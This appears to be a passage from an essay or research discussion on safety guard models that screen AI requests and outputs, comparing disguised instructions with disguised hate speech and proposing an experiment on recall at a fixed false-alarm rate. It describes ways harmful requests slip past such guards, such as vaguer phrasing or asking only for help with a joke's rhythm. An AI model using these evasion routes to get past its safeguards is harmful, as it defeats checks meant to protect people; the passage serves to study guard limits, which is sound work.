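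A guard has one advantage over a platform, because it can also use the request. If someone explicitly asks for a joke that demeans a religious group, a guard that checks the whole exchange can block the result no matter how subtle the punchline is. The advantage disappears if the user makes a vaguer request, or writes the joke elsewhere and asks only for help with the rhythm. The guard also can't determine whether the user plans to post the text, give it to a fictional villain as dialogue or train moderators with it.

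Researchers could easily test this argument by giving one guard that reads whole exchanges both disguised instructions and disguised hate, along with harmless texts in the same styles. They would hold the false-alarm rate fixed and compare how far recall falls for each kind of disguised text. If recall fell equally for both, the argument would be wrong.

Output screening has an advantage only when the harmful part has to appear in the text in a form that the guard can recognise, which doesn't depend simply on whether the harm is technical or social. A scam email, for example, has to be clear to its victim but also look innocent, so a guard that checks only the email may find nothing wrong with it.
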